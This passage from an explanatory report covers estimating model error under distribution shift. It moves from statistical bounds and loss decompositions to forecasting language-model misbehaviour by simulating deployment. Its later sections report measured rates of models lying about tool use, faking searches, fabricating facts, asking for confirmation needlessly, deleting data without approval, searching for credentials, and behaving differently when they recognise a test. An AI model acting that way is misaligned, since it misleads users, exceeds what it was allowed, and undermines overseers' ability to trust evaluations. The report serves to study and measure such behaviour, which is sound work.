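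Mishra and Liu found that the critic's goals conflict where the two distributions overlap, because it has to agree with the model on training cases and disagree on similar operating cases. Their version, ODD, reduces the reward for disagreeing on operating cases that a domain classifier classifies as training cases. This assumes that the model's error rate in the overlapping region is no higher in operation than in training. They compared the two bounds with estimators from the previous section, mostly on image datasets. The table covers networks that were not trained to hide domain differences.

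| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Predictions that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 9.9% |
| Thresholding (entropy) | 6.6 points | 28.6% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Critic using raw scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| ODD using raw scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% |

Thresholding came closest to the true accuracy but overestimated it for about seven shifts in ten. The critic that used raw scores was more than twice as far off on average, but it almost always underestimated accuracy, which is the safer error. ODD was closer to the true accuracy than the critic. Both bounds allowed for a 1% chance of failure, but ODD's failed for 6.6% of shifts. For networks trained to hide domain differences, both bounds failed for about a quarter of shifts.

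The guarantee also depends on how well the search for a critic works. Training can't maximise disagreement directly, so it uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the substitutes in both methods can fail to find the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. Their own substitute found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. The earlier limits were therefore often lower, and so less cautious, than the method intended, though most were still above the true error rate.

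### Missing conditions

The range for 2% snow in the first section follows from a general formula. If conditions absent from the training data have operating share q, and R_known is the error rate on all other operating cases, then

(1 − q) R_known ≤ R_op ≤ (1 − q) R_known + q.

Suppose snow makes up 5% of the detector's operating frames and the other shares shrink in proportion. The other frames contribute 0.95 × 4.9 = 4.7 percentage points to the error rate, and snow can add anything from 0 to 5, so the error rate lies between 4.7% and 9.7%. If the carmaker is confident that the detector does no better in snow than in rain, and is wrong on at most half of snow frames, the range narrows to 4.9%–7.2%.

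Labelling a few frames can narrow the range further. If the detector misjudged 20 of 100 labelled snow frames, a 95% interval for its error rate in snow would run from about 13% to 29%. The range for the overall error rate would then be 5.3% to 6.1%, ignoring sampling error in the other conditions.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) divides a population in the same way to estimate the effect of a treatment. The data determine the effect for groups that include both treated and untreated people. For the other groups, the paper assumes the best and worst possible outcomes, which gives a range for the overall effect. This range can still show whether the treatment helps if the groups without overlap make up a small enough share of the population. The detector's range shows that its error rate is below 10%, but not whether it is below 5%.

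Missing overlap can make a guarantee impossible however many reference cases there are. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers systems that may decline to answer. Suppose a system must answer at least a share β of cases with an error rate of at most α on its answers. Even if it never errs on familiar cases, the unfamiliar share can be no more than

1 − (1 − α)β.

If the detector had to answer 98% of frames with at most 2% errors, the limit on snow frames would be about 4%, so no guarantee would be possible with 5% snow. If it had to answer only 95% of frames, it could decline every snow frame.

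### Limits on changes in the labels

A similar range can be calculated when P(y|x) may change, if one can put a limit on how much it changes. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) proves that without such a limit, the data are generally not enough to determine even which of two models will do better in a new population. Inputs from the new population are not enough to confirm the limit.

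Suppose the detector's error rate in each condition can rise or fall by up to 2 percentage points but can't fall below zero. The operating error rate then lies between 3.4% and 6.9%.

When comparing two models, it is better to calculate the range of the difference in their errors directly than to subtract their separate ranges. Suppose one model gives a patient a 30% risk of death and another gives 35%, while the true risk lies between 20% and 40%. The Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), lies between 0.170 and 0.250 for the first model and between 0.183 and 0.243 for the second. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a difference between −0.073 and 0.068. Because the true risk is the same for both models, the difference can only lie between −0.013 and 0.008.

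### Worst-case evaluation over a set of distributions

Sometimes the assessor knows the error rate in each condition but only a range for the operating mix. The assessor can then calculate the lowest and highest risk over a set Q of possible distributions:

min_{P in Q} R_P(f) ≤ R_op(f) ≤ max_{P in Q} R_P(f).

Suppose night makes up between 10% and 40% of the detector's operating frames, and day and rain share the rest in the ratio 5:2. If the night share is v, the overall error rate is 12% × v + 1.86% × (1 − v), so it lies between 2.9% and 5.9%. Because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for each condition, its extremes always occur at the limits of such a range. With limits on several shares, linear programming finds the mix with the highest error rate.

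Fixing the ratio of day to rain also narrows the error range. If the carmaker knew only the night share, the remaining frames could be all day or all rain, and the range would widen to 2.1%–7.2%. The imprecise profiles for small usage logs define similar sets of possible operating distributions.

Distributionally robust optimisation is a training method that chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of distributions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a version in which the set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training sample. In testing, the model stays fixed and only the distribution varies.

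A common objection is that wide sets give uninformative answers. If any mix is possible, the worst case for the detector is permanent night, with a 12% error rate. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) tests text classifiers on a scale from no shift to a test set containing only the hardest class to predict. Few systems will face that extreme. The worst case matters more when someone can choose the conditions, which is why *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) connects it with security and malicious attacks.

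For ordinary use, the usual response is to restrict the set with domain knowledge. The carmaker can look up the hours of darkness and compare traffic counts from different seasons. If these show that night driving always makes up between 25% and 35% of the total, the range narrows to 4.4%–5.4%. A limit on a share is easier to justify than a limit on an abstract distance, because a fleet manager can judge whether 40% night driving is plausible but not whether a Wasserstein distance of 20 is. Because the carmaker has an incentive to choose a narrow set, it should justify the limits before it knows how they affect the result.

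Domain knowledge can also determine which features are allowed to vary most. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives each feature its own weight in defining the set of possible operating distributions. Across 5,000 randomly altered test sets per experiment, models trained with these weights had better worst-case calibration and ranking of cases than models trained with equal weights. The worst of the 5,000 alterations can be milder than the worst case in the set of possible distributions.

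An assessor can fix the highest acceptable error rate and calculate how far the mix could change before the model exceeds it, which avoids having to choose a set of possible mixes. If the limit is 5% and the ratio of day to rain stays the same, the detector passes as long as night makes up no more than about 31% of frames. The expected share is 30%, so a small increase in night frames would push the error rate over the limit.

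Sets that vary only the share of each condition leave out changes within a condition. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested the effect of such changes on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Changing the mix of species within a rare group lowered one existing method's accuracy on the worst group by about 34.7%, although that method had done slightly better than the others on the original data. The paper's own method allows for changes both between and within groups. If the detector's night error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 20%, the range of its overall error rate for a night share of 10% to 40% would become 2.9%–9.1%.

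The worst-case error rate may be uncertain. Suppose the detector's error rate at night is 12%, and snow, which the training data lack, could replace up to 5% of the frames in any of these mixes. If the detector never failed in snow, the worst mix would contain no snow and the worst-case error rate would stay at 5.9%. If it always failed in snow, the worst-case error rate would be 10.6%. Labelled snow frames would narrow that range, but knowing the possible operating mixes exactly would not.

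## Measured performance losses and their causes

An assessor who has labels from both the training and operating settings can measure the change in performance directly by testing the same model on each. These measurements show how large the losses can be, and some further analysis can show what caused them.

### How far accuracy falls

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 kinds of model on 15 yes-or-no tasks with tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded facts. For each task they kept some groups, such as certain schools or regions, out of training and used them as the operating distribution. The table shows CatBoost's results on nine of the tasks. CatBoost, a model made of many decision trees, had the best average result in operation. The last column shows the drop for a trivial rule that always gives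 the more common answer in the reference data.

| Task | Groups differ in | Reference accuracy | Operating accuracy | Drop (points) | Drop for trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 94.3% | 58.4% | 35.9 | 25.8 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 72.7% | 58.2% | 14.5 | 31.4 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 81.4% | 69.0% | 12.4 | 41.2 |
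| High blood pressure | Body-mass category | 67.0% | 59.9% | 7.1 | 18.2 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 98.8% | 92.5% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Death of intensive-care patient | Type of insurance | 93.4% | 89.2% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Readmission of diabetic patient | Source of admission | 65.9% | 61.8% | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Income above a threshold | Region | 83.2% | 81.4% | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Unemployment | Education | 97.3% | 96.2% | 1.1 | 1.8 |

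CatBoost's accuracies on the sepsis task are no evidence that it can recognise sepsis in either setting, because a rule that always answers "no" would match them. That rule is right 98.8% of the time on the reference cases, of which 1.2% were positive, and 92.5% of the time in operation, where 7.5% were positive. In 13 of the 15 tasks, the trivial rule would lose at least as much accuracy as CatBoost. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that a change in the share of positive cases has made the right answer harder to guess.

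A model that loses less accuracy under domain shift isn't necessarily more accurate. On the income task, Gardner and colleagues found that the accuracy of DANN, a network trained to hide the differences between groups, fell only from 81.5% to 81.2% under the shift. CatBoost lost 1.8 points but was at least as accurate as DANN both with and without the shift.

The size of the change also varies for photographs and text, from an average of 23 points for Guillory and colleagues' natural shifts to 2.4 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 between the two reading tests. A study cited in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) found that the sepsis model the software company Epic supplies to hundreds of American hospitals also did substantially worse in use than Epic had claimed.

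### Splitting a loss into three parts

Cai and colleagues developed a method called Distribution Shift Decomposition to find out why a model does worse. It uses a third distribution of inputs, the shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

s(x) ∝ P_tr(x) P_op(x) / [ P_tr(x) + P_op(x) ].

Let r_tr(x) be the model's average loss on input x with labels from training, and r_op(x) its average loss with labels from operation. The change in risk is then the sum of three parts:

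- more hard cases: E_s[r_tr(X)] − E_tr[r_tr(X)]
- changed labels: E_s[r_op(X)] − E_s[r_tr(X)]
- unfamiliar inputs: E_op[r_op(X)] − E_s[r_op(X)]

Here, "changed labels" means a change in P(y|x), and "unfamiliar inputs" means inputs that are rare or absent in training. The middle comparison uses the shared distribution because comparing labels requires inputs that occur in both settings.

Suppose the pedestrian detector moves to the operating mix and its night error rate also rises from 12% to 20%.

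| Condition | Training share | Shared distribution | Operating share | Error rate in training | Error rate in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 70.5% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Rain | 15% | 19.6% | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Night | 5% | 9.8% | 30% | 12% | 20% |

The overall error rate rises from 2.0% in training to 7.3% in operation. On the shared distribution, it is 2.7% with the training error rates and 3.5% with the operating error rates. Of the 5.3-point rise, an increase in hard cases accounts for 0.7 points, changed labels for 0.8 and unfamiliar inputs for 3.8.

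At the operating mix, the higher night error rate accounts for 2.4 points of the loss, but only 0.8 of those points are in the changed-labels part. The other 1.6 are in the unfamiliar-inputs part, because night frames are much rarer in the shared distribution than in operation. The split also depends on how one defines the shared distribution. Making it proportional to the smaller of the two shares gives parts of 0.4, 0.6 and 4.3 points. Cai and colleagues found that such choices had little effect on their qualitative conclusions.

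The method estimates the parts by training a domain classifier and using its probabilities to weight both datasets towards the shared distribution. These weights vary less than importance weights. For the detector, the largest weight on a reference frame is about 2, instead of 6. But the method requires labelled operating cases, so it explains a loss that has already been measured. It also requires some overlap between the two datasets, and it works only for average losses, which excludes measures such as F1.

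### A different repair for each part

If the loss comes from a larger share of hard cases, developers can retrain the model with more weight on those cases, because the training data already contain the right labels for them. If the labels have changed, developers need new labels from operation or an extra input feature that accounts for the change. If the inputs are unfamiliar, developers need to collect examples of them.

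Reweighting reliably fixes only the first of these problems, because it changes how much each training case counts but adds no information about new cameras or snow. It can also use inputs that are rare in training, such as the detector's night frames, but with less precision.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by predicting whether people had a job. They built each shift themselves, so they knew its cause.

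| | West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | Only people up to 25 in training | Too many people up to 25 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in operation | 61% | 66% | 69% |
| Loss from more hard cases | 0.8 points | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Loss from changed labels | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Loss from unfamiliar inputs | 1.4 | 17.2 | 5.2 |
| Repair | Add education | Collect data on all ages | Reweight |
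| Accuracy after repair | 70% | 73% | 80% |

The model trained on data from West Virginia correctly predicted employment for 70% of people there. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. The model's inputs left out education, so people with the same recorded facts had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method correctly attributed most of the loss to this change in the relationship between inputs and labels. When the training data contained nobody over 25, it attributed almost all of the loss to unfamiliar inputs.

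The result for reweighting is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 11 points to 80%, although the whole loss was 7.5 points and the increase in hard cases accounted for only 2.0 of them. A repair can therefore gain more than the part of the loss it targets, since retraining can also improve a model in ways unrelated to the shift. But a model with newly collected data on all ages reached only 73%, so it is doubtful that reweighting alone produced the gain.

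Cai and colleagues also examined satellite photographs from fMoW, where the task is to recognise land use. The training photographs date from before 2013 and the operating photographs from 2016 or later, and the two sets have different mixes of regions. They compared ordinary training with DANN, using each network's internal features as the inputs.

| Loss from | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
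| More hard cases | 2.8 points | 0.3 |
| Changed labels | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN made the features more alike in the two periods, as intended, but it was no more accurate on the newer photographs. If the detector's features no longer distinguished day from night, they could have the same distribution in training and operation. But the detector would make more errors in operation on frames with the same features, because more of those frames would be night frames. The loss would then come from changed labels instead of unfamiliar inputs, but it would be no smaller.

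### How common changed labels are

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the decomposition to build WhyShift, a collection of distribution shifts in tabular data with known causes. The table gives the performance drops for a boosted-tree model.

| Task | Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
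| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

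Changed labels caused most of the drop in every shift from one place to another. The income model was right for 81.7% of people in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency as a feature raised its accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and reduced the drop to 2.1 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that missing features are the usual reason for changed labels in tabular data. They expect the problem to be rarer with photographs and text, which usually contain most of what a person needs to label them. The satellite result for ordinary training fits this view, but it comes from only one dataset.

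They also propose a way to find where new labels would help most. They train one model on data from each setting, weighting both datasets towards the shared distribution, and use a small decision tree to describe the inputs on which the two models differ most. For predicting income in California and Puerto Rico, these inputs included college-educated full-time workers in fields such as management, finance and law. The carmaker could use the same approach to decide which roads to film.

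The drops in TableShift were related to changes in class frequencies, but a change in either P(x) or P(y|x) can alter those frequencies, so this relation doesn't establish a different cause. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drops and their measure of concept shift. That measure compares a network's internal features in the two settings without using labels, so it can't detect a change in P(y|x) if the inputs stay the same. The WhyShift analysis used labels from both settings, so it is better evidence of what causes the losses.

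Both benchmarks consist largely of shifts that researchers chose because performance fell. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if the accuracy of well-tuned models differed by a statistically significant amount between the two settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that changed labels were the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs of settings (87% in another passage), but they counted only pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. The share could be quite different among milder shifts. On older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on one group did nearly as well on the other as the best model of its kind. A developer who expects a typical loss to match the benchmark average will probably be too pessimistic.

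### Whether a larger shift means a larger loss

The performance loss depends on the model as well as the size of the shift. When the two detectors in the first section moved from the training mix to the operating mix, the error rate rose by 2.9 points for one and 0.8 for the other. A measure of shift might still be a useful guide to the loss for similar models on similar tasks.

Some evidence links larger distribution shifts to larger performance losses. In Ben-David and colleagues' study of product reviews, error rates rose with the distance between categories. In TableShift, the correlation between the drop in accuracy and the squared change in the share of positive cases was about 0.7. Part of that relation is unavoidable, because a rule that always predicts the more common answer loses exactly as much accuracy as that answer loses in frequency.

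Gardner and colleagues also report that reference accuracy and the change in class frequency together explain 99% of the variation in operating accuracy. Two of the individual tasks are hard to reconcile with this figure. CatBoost lost 12 points of accuracy on the health-insurance task, where the share of positive cases changed by 41 points, but 36 points on the student task, where the share changed by only 26. A straight-line formula that fits the milder tasks can't closely predict accuracy on both.

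Companies that run models often monitor changes in the input features because labels arrive late. According to engineers' accounts cited in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, these measurements correlate only weakly with actual performance losses. A failed database query that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect performance, while a short delay in updating one important feature may seriously reduce it.

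### When the data are faulty

Recorded inputs can change even when the population does not. Suppose the carmaker uses a light sensor to determine each frame's condition, and a faulty batch of sensors records one in five day frames as night. The recorded operating mix becomes 40% day, 20% rain and 40% night, and reweighting predicts an error rate of 6.0%. The true rate is still 4.9%, because the detector uses only the image.

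The fault can do more harm if the model uses the faulty values. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* examines a model that predicts which music-streaming subscribers will not renew. The paper simulates a drop in listening, a failed query that sets the recorded activity of half the users to zero, and both together. The table shows the average error, in points on a 100-point scale, of three estimates of F1, which combines precision and sensitivity.

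| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Query failed | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Importance weighting works well when users really listen less. When the query fails, many active users appear inactive, so the method gives more weight to reference users who really were inactive and who cancelled more often. Optimal transport matches each new case with reference cases and gives it their labels, which assumes that only the recorded features have changed. That assumption holds when the query fails, but not when users listen less, because more of them then cancel. When both changes occurred, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

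The paper's own method reproduces the fault in the labelled reference data. If a query failed, it blanks the same share of records and fills the gaps the way the company's software does. If a unit changed, such as the currency of prices, it converts the reference values to the new unit. It then weights the reference cases to match the operating population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and measures the model's performance on the altered cases.

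The paper tested this on 12 TableShift datasets and on data about subscriptions, loans and trips, adding simulated faults to real differences between populations. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing. The first column also equals the average size of the change in accuracy, whether up or down.

| Data | Assuming no change | Population only | Fault only | Both |
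|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loans | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Importance weighting barely helped with faults such as changed scales and category codes in the trip data. The model there predicts the logarithm of a trip's duration, and the estimate of its average error was off by 0.13 with or without weighting. Reproducing both the fault and the population change reduced the discrepancy to 0.01. For loans with missing values, however, the same method's estimates of F1 were off by 3.4 points, more than the 2.9 from assuming no change.

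The same approach can estimate how much a repair would improve performance. The assessor runs the test with and without the fault, keeping the current population and all other faults in place. In a simulated twelve-week period for the streaming service, many queries for user profiles had failed by week 6, but fixing them would have helped little. Correcting the list of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the monetary units was the most valuable repair, although a test on the old population suggested it would do slight harm. In week 12, updating the outdated listening records would have lowered F1, because the loss in sensitivity outweighed the gain in precision.

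These tests assume that engineers have identified the faults correctly. In a test that combined four faults, the estimates became less accurate as the method reproduced fewer of them. The weighting also assumes that cases with the same unaffected features still have the same distribution of other features and outcomes. In week 8 of the streaming example, the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply. The method missed the fall, which would have happened even without the simulated faults.

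## Forecasting language model behaviour from earlier conversations

People ask chatbots about almost anything, so a short list of conditions like day, rain and night cannot describe how they use them. Outsiders also rarely know a language model's training distribution, and without it they cannot calculate importance weights. But a developer about to release a new model usually has the conversations people held with the old one. If people will ask the new model for much the same things, the developer can treat those conversations as an operating sample, run the new model on them and count how often it misbehaves. The developer needs no weights, because the sample already contains each kind of request in roughly the proportions of real use. The carmaker could test a new pedestrian detector the same way, on frames from cars already on the road.

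In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method they call deployment simulation. They work for OpenAI and tested the method on its models. The conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments.

### From old conversations to predicted rates

A conversation opening h is everything up to and including one of the user's messages. If D_Y is the distribution of openings from the deployment of an old model Y, the predicted rate of behaviour c for a new model X is

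r_c(X → Y) = E_{h from D_Y}[ Pr(X's next reply to h shows c) ].

This is the new model's risk, with a loss of 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other. The rate after release is the same kind of average, taken over the openings that X itself receives in the real product. The prediction is right if the two sets of openings lead to the behaviour equally often, and if X replies to each opening in the simulation as it would in the product.

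Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. For each tracked behaviour, GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies using fixed instructions, and the researchers recorded the share it flagged. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. They simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating several had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

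The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 behaviours, including hateful content, help with violent crime and false claims to have finished a task. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The predicted rates are averages over the remaining users, so a particular group of users may see quite different rates, as Zhao's argument about user-specific reliability implies.

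### When the researchers fixed their predictions

The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but the dates they give for measuring the outcomes imply a release on 5 March. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They report the April predictions. Nobody could have fitted these to the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

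After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the figures it compared the predictions with, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

### Predicted and actual rates

The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
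|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

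*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Both figures are less impressive than they look. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next, so even a crude prediction will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error factor is about 1.5 for both.

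The registered test of whether the simulation beat the old rates found no overall gain (p = 0.66). It scored each prediction p against the observed share θ of flagged replies by

−[ θ log p + (1 − θ) log(1 − p) ],

where lower is better. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. This score gives most weight to common behaviours. Predicting a rate for fabricated facts that was 2.5 times too low cost about 40 times as much as predicting one for extremism that was 3.5 times too low.

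The method did better when rates changed a lot. Among behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For GPT-5.4, its estimate was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was on 8 of 11 such behaviours, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is useful because developers most want warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much, so a developer can't apply the method only where it works better.

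Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which covers nine kinds of disallowed content and uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate for one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the usual test 7 times. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave no direction. The simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the usual test for six of the nine kinds (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

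### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A prediction can fail because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own deployment. The total error factor is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ].

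The ratio in the first brackets compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithful the test environment is. Suppose the predicted rate is 10 per 100,000, the simulated rate on the model's own conversations is 15, and the real rate is 30. The changed conversations then account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, which multiply to give a total factor of 3. If the real rate were 10, the prediction would be correct only because the two errors happened to cancel.

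For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. A larger sample of conversations would not have helped, just as more frames from the old cameras could not reveal the pedestrian detector's errors with the new ones.

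A developer can measure part of this error before release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its known rates. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 replies, against 56.0 in reality. Raising the GPT-5.4 prediction of 36.5 in the same proportion would have given 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. The same correction would have improved the predictions for hate, self-harm and violence, but worsened those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. The correction assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally.

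The error from changed conversations was smaller, but the four models in the study came out within seven months of each other and people used them in similar ways. Even so, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which they had not done themselves.

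A major new feature would be harder to allow for. If a new model can book flights and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no bookings, so the simulation does not cover that part of the new model's use. People may also trust a better model with more delicate tasks. The openings contain the old model's replies, whereas in real use the new model would be continuing from its own replies.

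### Simulating tools for coding agents

The test environment matters even more for coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. The results of those calls depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to write what each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A judge model was then given the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator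 had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulator, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation is realistic.

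OpenAI has since published forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it ran GPT-5.5 on conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment and estimated, for example, that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. For coding tasks inside the company, it predicted slightly more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor.

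OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Because there were so few flags, sampling error alone means the reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was less convincing than in the earlier study.

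OpenAI published both cards when it released the models, and their forecast sections give no rates from after release. Williams and colleagues compare predictions with outcomes only for models up to GPT-5.4. A fair comparison for Astra would also have to account for employees giving a more capable agent different work.

### Evaluation awareness

The earlier sections assumed that a model responds to the same kind of case in the same way in a test and in use. But a language model may recognise a test from cues that real requests lack, and behave better than it otherwise would. When this happens, the model's error rates in the test do not predict its error rates in operation, even if the assessor matches the test topics to those of real requests.

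Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before replying, for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it. The table compares real conversations with tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

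| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

In simulated deployment, the copy labelled 5.1% of transcripts as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations. Ordinary coding and mathematics tests were as easy to recognise as the alignment tests, mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the two measures based on its reasoning are more relevant to its behaviour.

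The result for GPT-5.2 did not fully carry over to Astra. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated Codex runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so the difference may partly reflect Astra itself. Reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in simulated and real runs. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better record, but awareness that doesn't appear in its reasoning could still do so.

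Awareness was far more common in some outside tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed it in 41.1% to 50.6% of Astra's runs, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Errors in the grading

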